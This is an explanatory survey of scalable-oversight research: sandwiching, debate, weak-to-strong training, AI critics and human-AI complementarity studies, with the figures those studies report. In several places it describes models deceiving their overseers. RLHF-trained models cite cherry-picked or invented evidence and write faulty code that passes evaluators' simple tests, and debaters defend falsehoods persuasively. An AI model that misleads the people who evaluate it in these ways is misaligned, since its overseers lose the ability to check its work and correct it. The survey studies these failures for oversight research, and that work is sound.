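# Scalable oversight experiments that require a capability gap between model and overseer

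## What do these experiments test, and why do they need a model that outperforms its overseer?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Companies that train language models rely heavily on people's judgement of the models' output, and that judgement becomes less reliable as the output becomes harder to check. Researchers in this field look for supervision methods that still work when people can no longer reliably judge the output on their own. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it in terms of making a limited amount of human oversight go as far as possible.

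Scalable oversight is still experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using it in production. Three families of experiment test the candidate methods: sandwiching, debate and weak-to-strong training. Each needs a model that beats its overseer (the person or weaker model supervising it) at the task, because of how ordinary training by human feedback fails.

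### Where human feedback stops working

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards outputs that evaluators approve of, so it favours correct outputs only to the extent that evaluators can recognise them.

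Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that RLHF works very well when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. They give the example of a model that produces a million lines of intricate code, where nobody could say with confidence whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful without making it truthful.

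*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect. In its experiments, 35 people checked answers about long reading passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students of computing or electronics checked programs, with ten minutes each. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading questions and 14 on the programs, but the share of correct output barely changed. In one version of the reading experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned habits such as citing cherry-picked or invented evidence and writing faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tend to write.

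The exact figures warrant caution because the models were small and the evaluators had limited time. For programs, the model was rewarded only for passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for how these evaluators check code, which makes that half of the result less surprising. Still, nobody in the study set out to build a misleading model. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because both datasets came with trusted answers that the evaluators did not see.

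### What an informative experiment needs

An informative test of a method meant to help overseers needs an overseer who does poorly alone, a model that does better, and ground truth (answers the researcher trusts to be correct) that the overseer can't see.

An invented example shows what each of these is for. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The overseer alone gets 55 right, barely better than chance. The model alone gets 75, and the answer key gets 100. The overseer then answers the questions again with the model's help. A score of 55 would mean the method didn't help. The overseer would score 75 by simply accepting every answer the model gives. The scores of interest are those above 75, where the overseer has kept the model's correct answers and rejected some of its wrong ones.

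If an overseer already gets 90 right alone, the method has little to fix, and a second score of 90 would not show whether the method is useless or merely unneeded. Bowman and colleagues ran into this problem on both of their tasks, where one of the five participants scored far above the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on reading) and also beat the model. They left both people out of the results because the design depends on participants lacking something the model can supply.

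If the model's score instead dropped to 55, the same as the overseer's, the pair might still reach 60 together, since two mediocre guessers with different blind spots can do better jointly than alone. That result would show the benefit of pooling opinions, but it would be little evidence about supervising a more capable model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had a model judge debates between copies of itself, with nothing hidden from the judge, and concluded that this setup was not very informative about scalable oversight.

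The model shouldn't be perfect either. If it got all 100 right, the most gullible overseer in the world would score 100 too.

Finally, the researcher needs an answer key to tell whether the oversight worked. Without one, the researcher can still see how often the overseer and model agree. Suppose they agree on 90 of the 100 questions. If the ten disagreements are all on questions the model got wrong, the overseer has scored 85. If they are all on questions the model got right, the overseer has scored 65. The first result is a success and the second is a failure, but the researcher can't distinguish them without the key. The overseer must not see the key while judging, or it could score 100 by copying the answers.

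### Three ways of setting this up

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) introduced sandwiching. Non-experts, who are less capable than the model at some task, try to get reliable work out of it. Experts, who are more capable than the model at that task, check the result only at the end, though a trusted answer key can be used instead.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer to a judge who may ask it questions. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, however capable the consultant is.

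In weak-to-strong training, a small model acts as the overseer and labels a set of examples, with many mistakes. Researchers fine-tune a larger model on those labels to test whether it becomes more accurate than the overseer. Sandwiching and debate try to improve the overseer's judgement, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves that judgement unchanged and relies on the larger model to generalise correctly despite the overseer's errors.

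### Skill gaps and information gaps

A model can outperform its overseer because it is better at the task or because someone has withheld information from the overseer. Both kinds of gap are common in these experiments.

Experimenters can create an information gap by hiding a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues had debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, argue over questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and some short verified quotations. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge gives the judge almost no help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same method with language models and pointed out that every participant can then be the same model. For example, GPT-4-Turbo debaters with access to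 the story argue before a GPT-4-Turbo judge that can't see it.

A skill gap comes from better reasoning or knowledge, and it remains when both sides see the same material. This suggests that experimenters can distinguish it from an information gap by giving the overseer all the material the model has. If the overseer catches up, the gap was one of information.

Kenton and colleagues argue that the difference matters a good deal. A superhuman system's advantages over people will probably include mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should use gaps in these abilities too. Experimenters may also read too much into a success. A judge who hasn't seen the story may do better after a debate simply because the debaters supplied the relevant passages. That is useful, but it doesn't show that debate can help someone follow reasoning that is beyond them. Still, an information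 gap is easy to create and control, and future models could have better access to information than their supervisors, though Khan and colleagues concede that this is only one of the ways a model could be ahead.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hide nothing from the judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The judge sees the entire programming problem or logic puzzle along with a proposed solution, and has to decide whether the solution is correct. Other designs are harder to classify. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The whole story was available, but the time limit had much the same effect as hiding most of it. They also used exam questions that drew on specialist knowledge most people don't have, which came far closer to a real skill gap.

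### Better than this overseer, or good enough at all?

Researchers can create a capability gap by using a stronger model or a weaker overseer. Burns and colleagues count it among the strengths of weak-to-strong training that it works with any pair of weak and strong models, so researchers don't need an expensive state-of-the-art system to study it. The gap in such a pair is relative, meaning only that the model is more capable than this particular overseer.

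Some methods may also work only if the model is good enough to argue, criticise, or generalise from flawed labels, however weak the overseer is. For example, seven-year-olds are much better at arithmetic than four-year-olds, but if two seven-year-olds don't understand long division, their debate about it won't help a four-year-old.

Cotra raised this possibility in the original sandwiching proposal, warning that the models of 2021 might not yet be powerful enough to help evaluators meaningfully or to take part in debates. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at five levels of capability to write critiques and revise answers. Only the larger models improved their own answers by revising them, which suggests that revision requires a minimum level of capability. The evidence from debate is less clear. When Michael and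 colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate no longer beat consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have been arguing at a human level, but they also allow that better prompts might have fixed this.

The overseer also needs some minimum ability, so researchers can't keep widening the gap by choosing weaker judges. The weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tried, a small open model called Gemma 7B, did no better after reading a debate, and they suspect it was too weak to learn much from one.

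The two effects are difficult to separate in practice, because stronger models tend both to clear the floor and to be further ahead of the overseer. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic, the model that challenges a proposed solution, was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those pairings were also the most capable in the study. Because they tested only five pairings, they acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the gap between critic and judge from that of broader differences in capability.

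This distinction matters most for proposals to impose a capability cap, meaning any rule or decision that stops people from training or using models above a set level. Researchers could still create a relative gap under a cap by choosing a weaker overseer. But if a method such as debate only starts to work at a level of ability above the cap, weakening the judge won't make it work. How much a cap would limit this research therefore depends on the minimum ability each experiment requires of the model.

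### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure the size of a gap in three main ways, and there is no general formula for converting between them.

The most direct measure of the gap is the difference in accuracy when each party does the task alone. In the invented example, it is 20 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues tested several pairings. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, a gap of 50 points. On programming problems, the larger of two Qwen models solved 73.7% and the smaller 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points. The gap depends on the task as much as on the models. If the questions are so easy that both models get nearly everything right, the gap disappears, even if one model is far more capable.

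The gap can also be estimated from the ratio of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. Burns and colleagues used models whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly ten million. The ratio is meaningful for these models because they shared a general architecture and training data. It would be a much rougher guide for models from different companies, since compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do.

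The third measure is the difference in Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. An Elo rating is a score fitted to wins and losses, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If the players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that player 1 wins is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

If player 1 leads by 400 points, then R₂ − R₁ is −400, the exponent is −1, and 10 to the power −1 is 0.1. The result is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91, so player 1 should win about 91% of the time. With a 200-point lead, the figure is about 76%, and with equal ratings it is 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating doesn't change the predictions. The 400 in the formula is just a chess convention.

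A debater wins a debate when the judge picks its answer. Khan and colleagues like this measure because they can compute it without an answer key. But it also means that a debater's Elo rating measures persuasiveness, so a debater could in principle raise its rating by defending falsehoods well.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use Elo to tie the size of a gap to the question of floors. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it, and give each model a separate rating in each role, since being good at catching deception is not the same as being good at deceiving. They then compare these with a general rating, g, taken from a public site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Between a lower threshold g₁ and an upper threshold g₂, they model the game rating as a straight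 line:

game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here E₁ is the rating of a model with no skill at the game, and α is the rate at which general ability turns into that skill. If α is 0.5, a 400-point gain in general rating raises the game rating by only 200 points. The line is flat below g₁, where a model can gain hundreds of points of general ability without playing any better, and above g₂, where players have already mastered the game.

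## How does sandwiching work, and what have people achieved with a stronger model's help?

Cotra's main example in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* is medical advice. The language model GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and in 2021 she suspected that it could advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But by default it tended to answer the way a random internet user might, because it imitates text. Someone who knows less medicine than the model therefore has trouble both getting its best advice and telling whether they've got it.

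Sandwiching turns this into an experiment by bringing in people who know more than the model does. In one of Cotra's examples, researchers fine-tune a model to write short programs, using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. They then try to match that model's performance using a process that people who can't code could carry out. In another example, people who speak only one of the two languages supervise a translation model, perhaps with a dictionary.

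The proposal doesn't specify how the less capable people should do this. They might train other models to explain technical terms to them, split a problem into pieces small enough to judge, or have the model explain its work in simpler language. Sandwiching is a way to compare such methods.

Cotra also set limits on which projects count. The task should be "fuzzy", meaning nobody can write down a formula for success. Go doesn't qualify: AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any person, but the rules determine the winner, so training the program needs no human judge. The project should also get more out of existing models: "If you're making the model larger, it doesn't count". She thought researchers could make meaningful progress with the models of 2021, but expected larger ones to make more interesting projects possible.

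### Two loops and two shortcuts

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research programme with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, adjusting their approach based on the results until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then compare the outcome with what they could achieve by supervising the model themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the oversight method, then run the inner loop again. They finish when they can say whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if none is, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do.

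Researchers hope that non-experts will eventually get the inner loop right on their first attempt without correction, because nobody will have an expert to correct them once models outperform the best experts. For the same reason, non-experts aren't allowed to use experts' help while they work, including anything experts have already written. In the medical example, non-clinicians couldn't consult a textbook.

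Bowman and colleagues simplified sandwiching in two ways for their experiment. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, so participants had to reach good answers with the model's help rather than produce a model that does well on its own. They also used an existing answer key instead of experts. A key is far cheaper than hiring specialists, but it can't be used to measure how well the same model would have done under expert supervision, which is the standard Cotra wanted non-experts to match.

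More recent work includes an expert again. In the design of *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert steers a model as it writes a software requirements document. An expert who takes no part in the writing then judges how closely the document fits what the user wanted.

### What people achieved with a chatbot's help in 2022

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied ten participants, five for each of two tasks, though the reported results cover only four people per task. One task used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other used QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about texts of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each question. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. This order slightly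 favours the unaided scores, since any skill participants gained from the first 100 questions would raise them.

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained through RLHF to be helpful. Participants could question it however they liked. A reset button cleared the model's memory of the conversation, so participants could start over when they suspected it was defending an earlier mistake.

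The table gives the accuracy Bowman and colleagues reported. The weighted votes combine four people's answers and count confident answers more heavily. "Best of 20" means the model reasoned through the question 20 times and a scoring model chose the most promising attempt.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Weighted vote, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
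| Model, simply asked | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five solved questions | 61.9% | not possible |
| Model, best of 20 | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both MMLU and QuALITY, individual participants using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score on its own, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. They still scored well below the expert figures, though these are only rough markers. The 90% for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who read without a time limit.

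### How far ahead was the model?

On MMLU, the model was hardly more capable than the participants. With a simple prompt, it scored 57.2%, the same as the average participant. The most elaborate prompting raised its score to 65.6%, about the same as the 66.0% that four people reached by voting. Participants who worked with the model may have improved mainly by combining its answers with their own, so this half of the experiment is weak evidence about supervising a more capable model.

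On QuALITY's reading questions, the gap between one person and the model at its best was about 18 points, but most of it came from the time limit. A gap in knowledge is more interesting, but the exam questions had only a very small one.

A model's score depends on how people question it. Participants found it useful to turn each of the four possible answers into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between. They also asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that the model wouldn't commit to a wrong answer and then argue for it. They learned to trust its answers about history but not its arithmetic. These habits got correct answers out of the model more often than the standard prompts did. The model may therefore have had much more knowledge than its solo scores suggest, in which case the real gap was wider than the table shows.

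The four-person averages also depend on leaving out the two participants who outperformed the model without its help. Bowman and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. The exclusion follows from the design, which needs people who do worse than the model on their own.

Excluding people who do very well alone still biases the result. They have little to gain from a weaker assistant and might even lose by listening to it, so the experiment omits the cases in which help was most likely to fail. Excluding them also lowers the unaided average. Including the trivia expert would raise that average on MMLU from 57.2% to about 62.6%, slightly above the model's score with five solved examples. The researchers acknowledge this selection effect. They could have avoided most of it by screening people on separate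 questions before the experiment began.

The participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This broke the rules of sandwiching, since someone overseeing a model on questions that nobody can answer gets no such feedback. Bowman and colleagues allowed it so that people could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. The feedback itself seems to have improved accuracy little, since scores rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The larger problem is that it removed the hardest part of the inner loop, deciding without an answer key that a method has become reliable enough to use.

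There is reason to think people would have decided too early. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. Of the pooled answers given at the maximum confidence of 99%, 19% were wrong on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

One of the wrong answers shows how this happens. The question was which style of leadership got the most work out of participants in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant questioned the model carefully, asking about the options one at a time and starting new conversations in between. The model replied that democratic leadership had produced the most work, and later that authoritarian leadership had been the least effective. According to the answer key, the correct answer was authoritarian. Asking again in a new conversation exposes guessing, but it doesn't help much when the model makes the same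 mistake each time.

### Models that write critiques

In a conversation, the person has to work out what to ask. Another approach is to have a model point out the flaws in a piece of work and let the person decide whether each complaint is fair. One of the two main experiments of this kind predates ChatGPT and the other used models from the GPT-4 family, but later studies still build on their designs.

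Saunders and colleagues worked with summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. They asked evaluators to find as many faults as they could in summaries written by the model, summaries written honestly by a person, and summaries in which a person had planted a subtle flaw. Half of the evaluators also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

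With help, people found about 50% more faults. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating for those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. People might have accepted bad criticisms, so more complaints don't always mean better judgement. The planted flaws provided a check because whoever planted one knew exactly what it was. Evaluators found these flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid fell only slightly, from 73% to 71%.

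The model was not obviously better than these evaluators at anything. It had learned to write critiques by imitating people from the same pool, and human critiques were still substantially more helpful than its own. The evaluators were also told to read only as much of each long text as they needed. The model seems to have helped by pointing out things they had missed. A model can therefore be a useful assistant without outperforming anyone, but an experiment that shows this provides little evidence about how to oversee a model that outperforms its overseers.

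Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, but in more than 30% of the strongest model's. Larger models were also better critics, and this outweighed the added difficulty of criticising their summaries. When each model criticised its own summaries, the larger ones produced helpful critiques more often.

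If that pattern held in general, a model's ability to expose its own mistakes would keep pace with its ability to make subtle ones. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think that it must. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetising words. They also found that models could sometimes recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain what was wrong, and they saw no clear sign of this gap shrinking as models grew. Critiques would not help an overseer with flaws that the model can't explain.

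*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to computer code and to people less capable than the model. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used those ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT through RLHF.

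The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own errors. The weaker preference on ChatGPT's own errors is unsurprising, since a person had already caught each of them and CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs.

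This comes closer to a skill gap than anything in the 2022 experiments, though part of the difference was in effort. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. They rank lack of knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of some bugs third. They also say that some programmers could surely have beaten the model.

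To test people and the model together, the researchers gave contractors a critique from CriticGPT to edit. These teams wrote more thorough reviews than people did alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly deleted things from the critique and seldom added a problem that the model had missed. CriticGPT often complained about trivia or reported bugs that didn't exist, and the teams did this less than CriticGPT alone, though more than unaided people.

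OpenAI also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people judge, because the critic had also selected the answers most likely to be bad. That selection is still useful for cleaning up training data.

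Larger models missed fewer bugs, but the researchers estimated by naive extrapolation that an ordinary ChatGPT-style model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the gains from critique training. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the assisted reviews produces better models, which is the end goal. They assumed it does, while noting that a critic could also introduce consistent biases into the training data.

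### When the model is well ahead

By 2025, researchers could run these experiments with models that clearly outperformed ordinary evaluators. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team had people recruited online check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

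With a gap like that, asking people to review everything would make the results worse, so the team had them check only the sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. To measure confidence, the team ran the fact-checker up to 50 times per sentence and calculated the share of runs that agreed. When more than 62% agreed, the team kept its verdict. On the remaining 280 sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Combining the two this way raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

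So people did improve on the results of a model that scored nearly 13 points higher than they did, but the improvement came from sentences where they were still better than the model. The choice of cut-off also slightly inflated the gain, because the team picked 62% from the range that worked best on the same sentences used to measure the gain.

Jain and colleagues then gave people help with the 280 uncertain sentences. A list of search results and quoted evidence helped most, raising individual accuracy on those sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When several people voted on each sentence with this evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Part of that last improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again, and in a later round the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance.

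In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a much wider range of questions, but it helped far less. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets, covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 non-experts and GPT-5-mini, the smaller version of a 2025 OpenAI model, answered them. The researchers excluded one dataset that was too easy for the model. On the remaining test questions, a majority vote of people scored 49.9% and the model scored 68.9%.

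Sending the model's uncertain questions to people raised overall accuracy by 0.4 points to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect. The researchers estimate that a study like theirs would detect a real effect of that size only about 5% of the time. The possible gain was also limited, because people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The model's confidence was a poor guide to that choice, since it was similar for right and wrong answers.

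An important difference from the DeepMind study, where people did better than the fact-checker on the questions it was least sure about, is that people in the study by Xu and colleagues still did worse than the model on such questions, at 28.4% against 37.7%. When the researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, human accuracy rose to 38.3%. This was a big improvement for the people, but it put them only 0.6 points ahead of the model, a lead of less than one question on a 122-question test.

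A stronger model's help still makes people more accurate, but the amount they add to what the model could do alone seems to shrink as the capability gap widens. They added about 10 points in 2022, a point or two (perhaps a little more with evidence) in 2025, and roughly nothing in 2026. The studies differ in too many other ways to treat this as a trend. Bowman's handful of participants held long conversations with the model, averaging 11 exchanges on MMLU, whereas the later studies recruited hundreds of people online and showed them fixed output that they couldn't question. DeepMind's participants could search the web, on a task where ordinary research skills help a lot. The 2026 study includes some graduate-level science questions, which a lay person may have no way to begin answering. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have produced very different results.

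### Help that people trust too much

Oversight is meant to catch the model's mistakes, but an average gain in accuracy doesn't show how people do when the model is wrong. In the 2026 study, seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. People mostly improved by adopting the model's correct answers. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

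DeepMind's experiment helps to explain this, because Jain and colleagues varied what people saw. In one version, people saw the evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdict. When the AI was right, they were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71% without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who had no help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong.

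People who saw only the search results and quoted evidence gained less when the AI was right, reaching 79%. When it was wrong, they did no worse than without help, scoring 64% against 61.5% unaided. This may be because people can check evidence themselves instead of just agreeing with a verdict, and the AI may have found the right web page even when its verdict was wrong.

This advantage disappeared in a later round, by which time people from the same pool had become better at the task. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and showing people the AI's verdicts along with its confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were alone. Assistance that helps beginners in a one-off experiment may therefore be useless, or harmful, for evaluators who do the job every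 day.

One way to avoid misplaced trust is to hide the model's answer to the main question and have people answer only parts of that question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, pass the ones it was unsure about to people, and assemble the final answer. On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 points for long texts and by 10 for fact-checking. People also didn't show the same tendency to improve only where the model was right. For graduate-level science questions, however, accuracy fell by about 42 points. Each dataset had only a few low-confidence questions, so the individual figures are rough.

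Splitting up the question made no difference on the three datasets about detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might have been acting deceptively, the model produced sub-questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the people helping it had no chance to say so. The model's confidence was about as informative as a coin toss on these datasets. One of the three was the only dataset of the nine on which unaided people did slightly better than the model, with 83.3% against 81.7%, but neither method of combining their judgement with the model's made use of what they could contribute.

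## How is debate meant to help a weaker judge, and why did early debates fail?

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini chose which parts of a question people saw, and nobody was assigned to point out what it left out. Debate assigns this to a second model, which wins by exposing the first one's mistakes.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents debate as a game, starting from the observation that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. People can demonstrate how to pick up a block with a robot arm. They can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognise a good one. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for people to notice, so a second system has to point it out. That criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it, so the debate continues until the disagreement comes down to something the judge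 can settle.

### The game, step by step

Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses. Developers would train a model by having it debate itself, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

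In this version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign one debater the wrong answer instead, so they know which debater should win.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, and nothing about the beaches or the weather. That is enough if both debaters always make their strongest reply, because a debater with a better objection would have used it. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Alaska was the wrong answer.

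They also use the example of counting prime numbers, which shows more clearly how a dispute narrows. In a small case, Alice might claim that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can tell whether a given number is prime, but has no time to count them all. In each round, Alice must split the disputed range in half and say how many primes are in each half. Bob then challenges one half.

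| Disputed range | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 isn't | 9 |

The judge notices that 9 is 3 times 3, and Alice loses. Her two halves have to add up to her total, so if the total is false, her claim about at least one half must be false too. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first million or so numbers takes 20 rounds, and the judge still checks only one number.

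### What a limited judge could decide

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, can be used to describe which problems debate can help a judge solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q.

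Working alone, such a judge can solve the class of problems called P. If a single model can offer it a piece of evidence, x, the judge can also settle any question whose answer is easy to check once someone has found it. This larger class is NP. Debate adds a reply, y, from an opponent, and Alice wins if:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x that Alice can make such that, for every reply Bob can give, the judge finds in her favour. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which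 optimal debate gives the right answer.

The result belongs to a family of theorems about interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single prover can do this for everything in PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the single-prover theorem fails when the problem depends on a black box, which the parties can consult but can't write down as a formula. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, and adding a second, competing prover gets around this difficulty. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead extends single-prover proofs to computations that consult a black box.

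The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge never makes a mistake in its small task. Irving and colleagues call the link to complexity theory an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. They also note that their method of settling disputes about a long simulation fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose a series of accidents that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely outcome.

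### Why the debaters have to be good

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. It holds in the prime-counting game because if Alice's total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob can tell which. If Bob miscounts and challenges the half that Alice got right, the judge will eventually check a number that Alice described correctly, letting her win with a false answer.

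So the theorem offers no guarantee about weak debaters. One line of argument is good evidence about the arguments nobody made only if the debaters would have found any better ones. Similarly, a Go novice can tell who won a game by counting the score, but a game between two beginners is weak evidence about the best opening move.

Real models won't play perfectly, so debate depends on how nearly perfect debaters behave. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments without deliberately misleading the judge, but admit that this is "far from a solid argument". The debaters also need to be evenly matched, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. Using the same model on both sides solves this. A harder problem is that training may be unstable, because two models that have learned to be honest could forget how to expose lies, which would let lying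 win debates again.

Debate also needs a judge who is good enough. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and some questions involve concepts a judge can't follow.

The paper's one formal experiment used no language, which let it come close to optimal play. The judge was a small neural network that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%.

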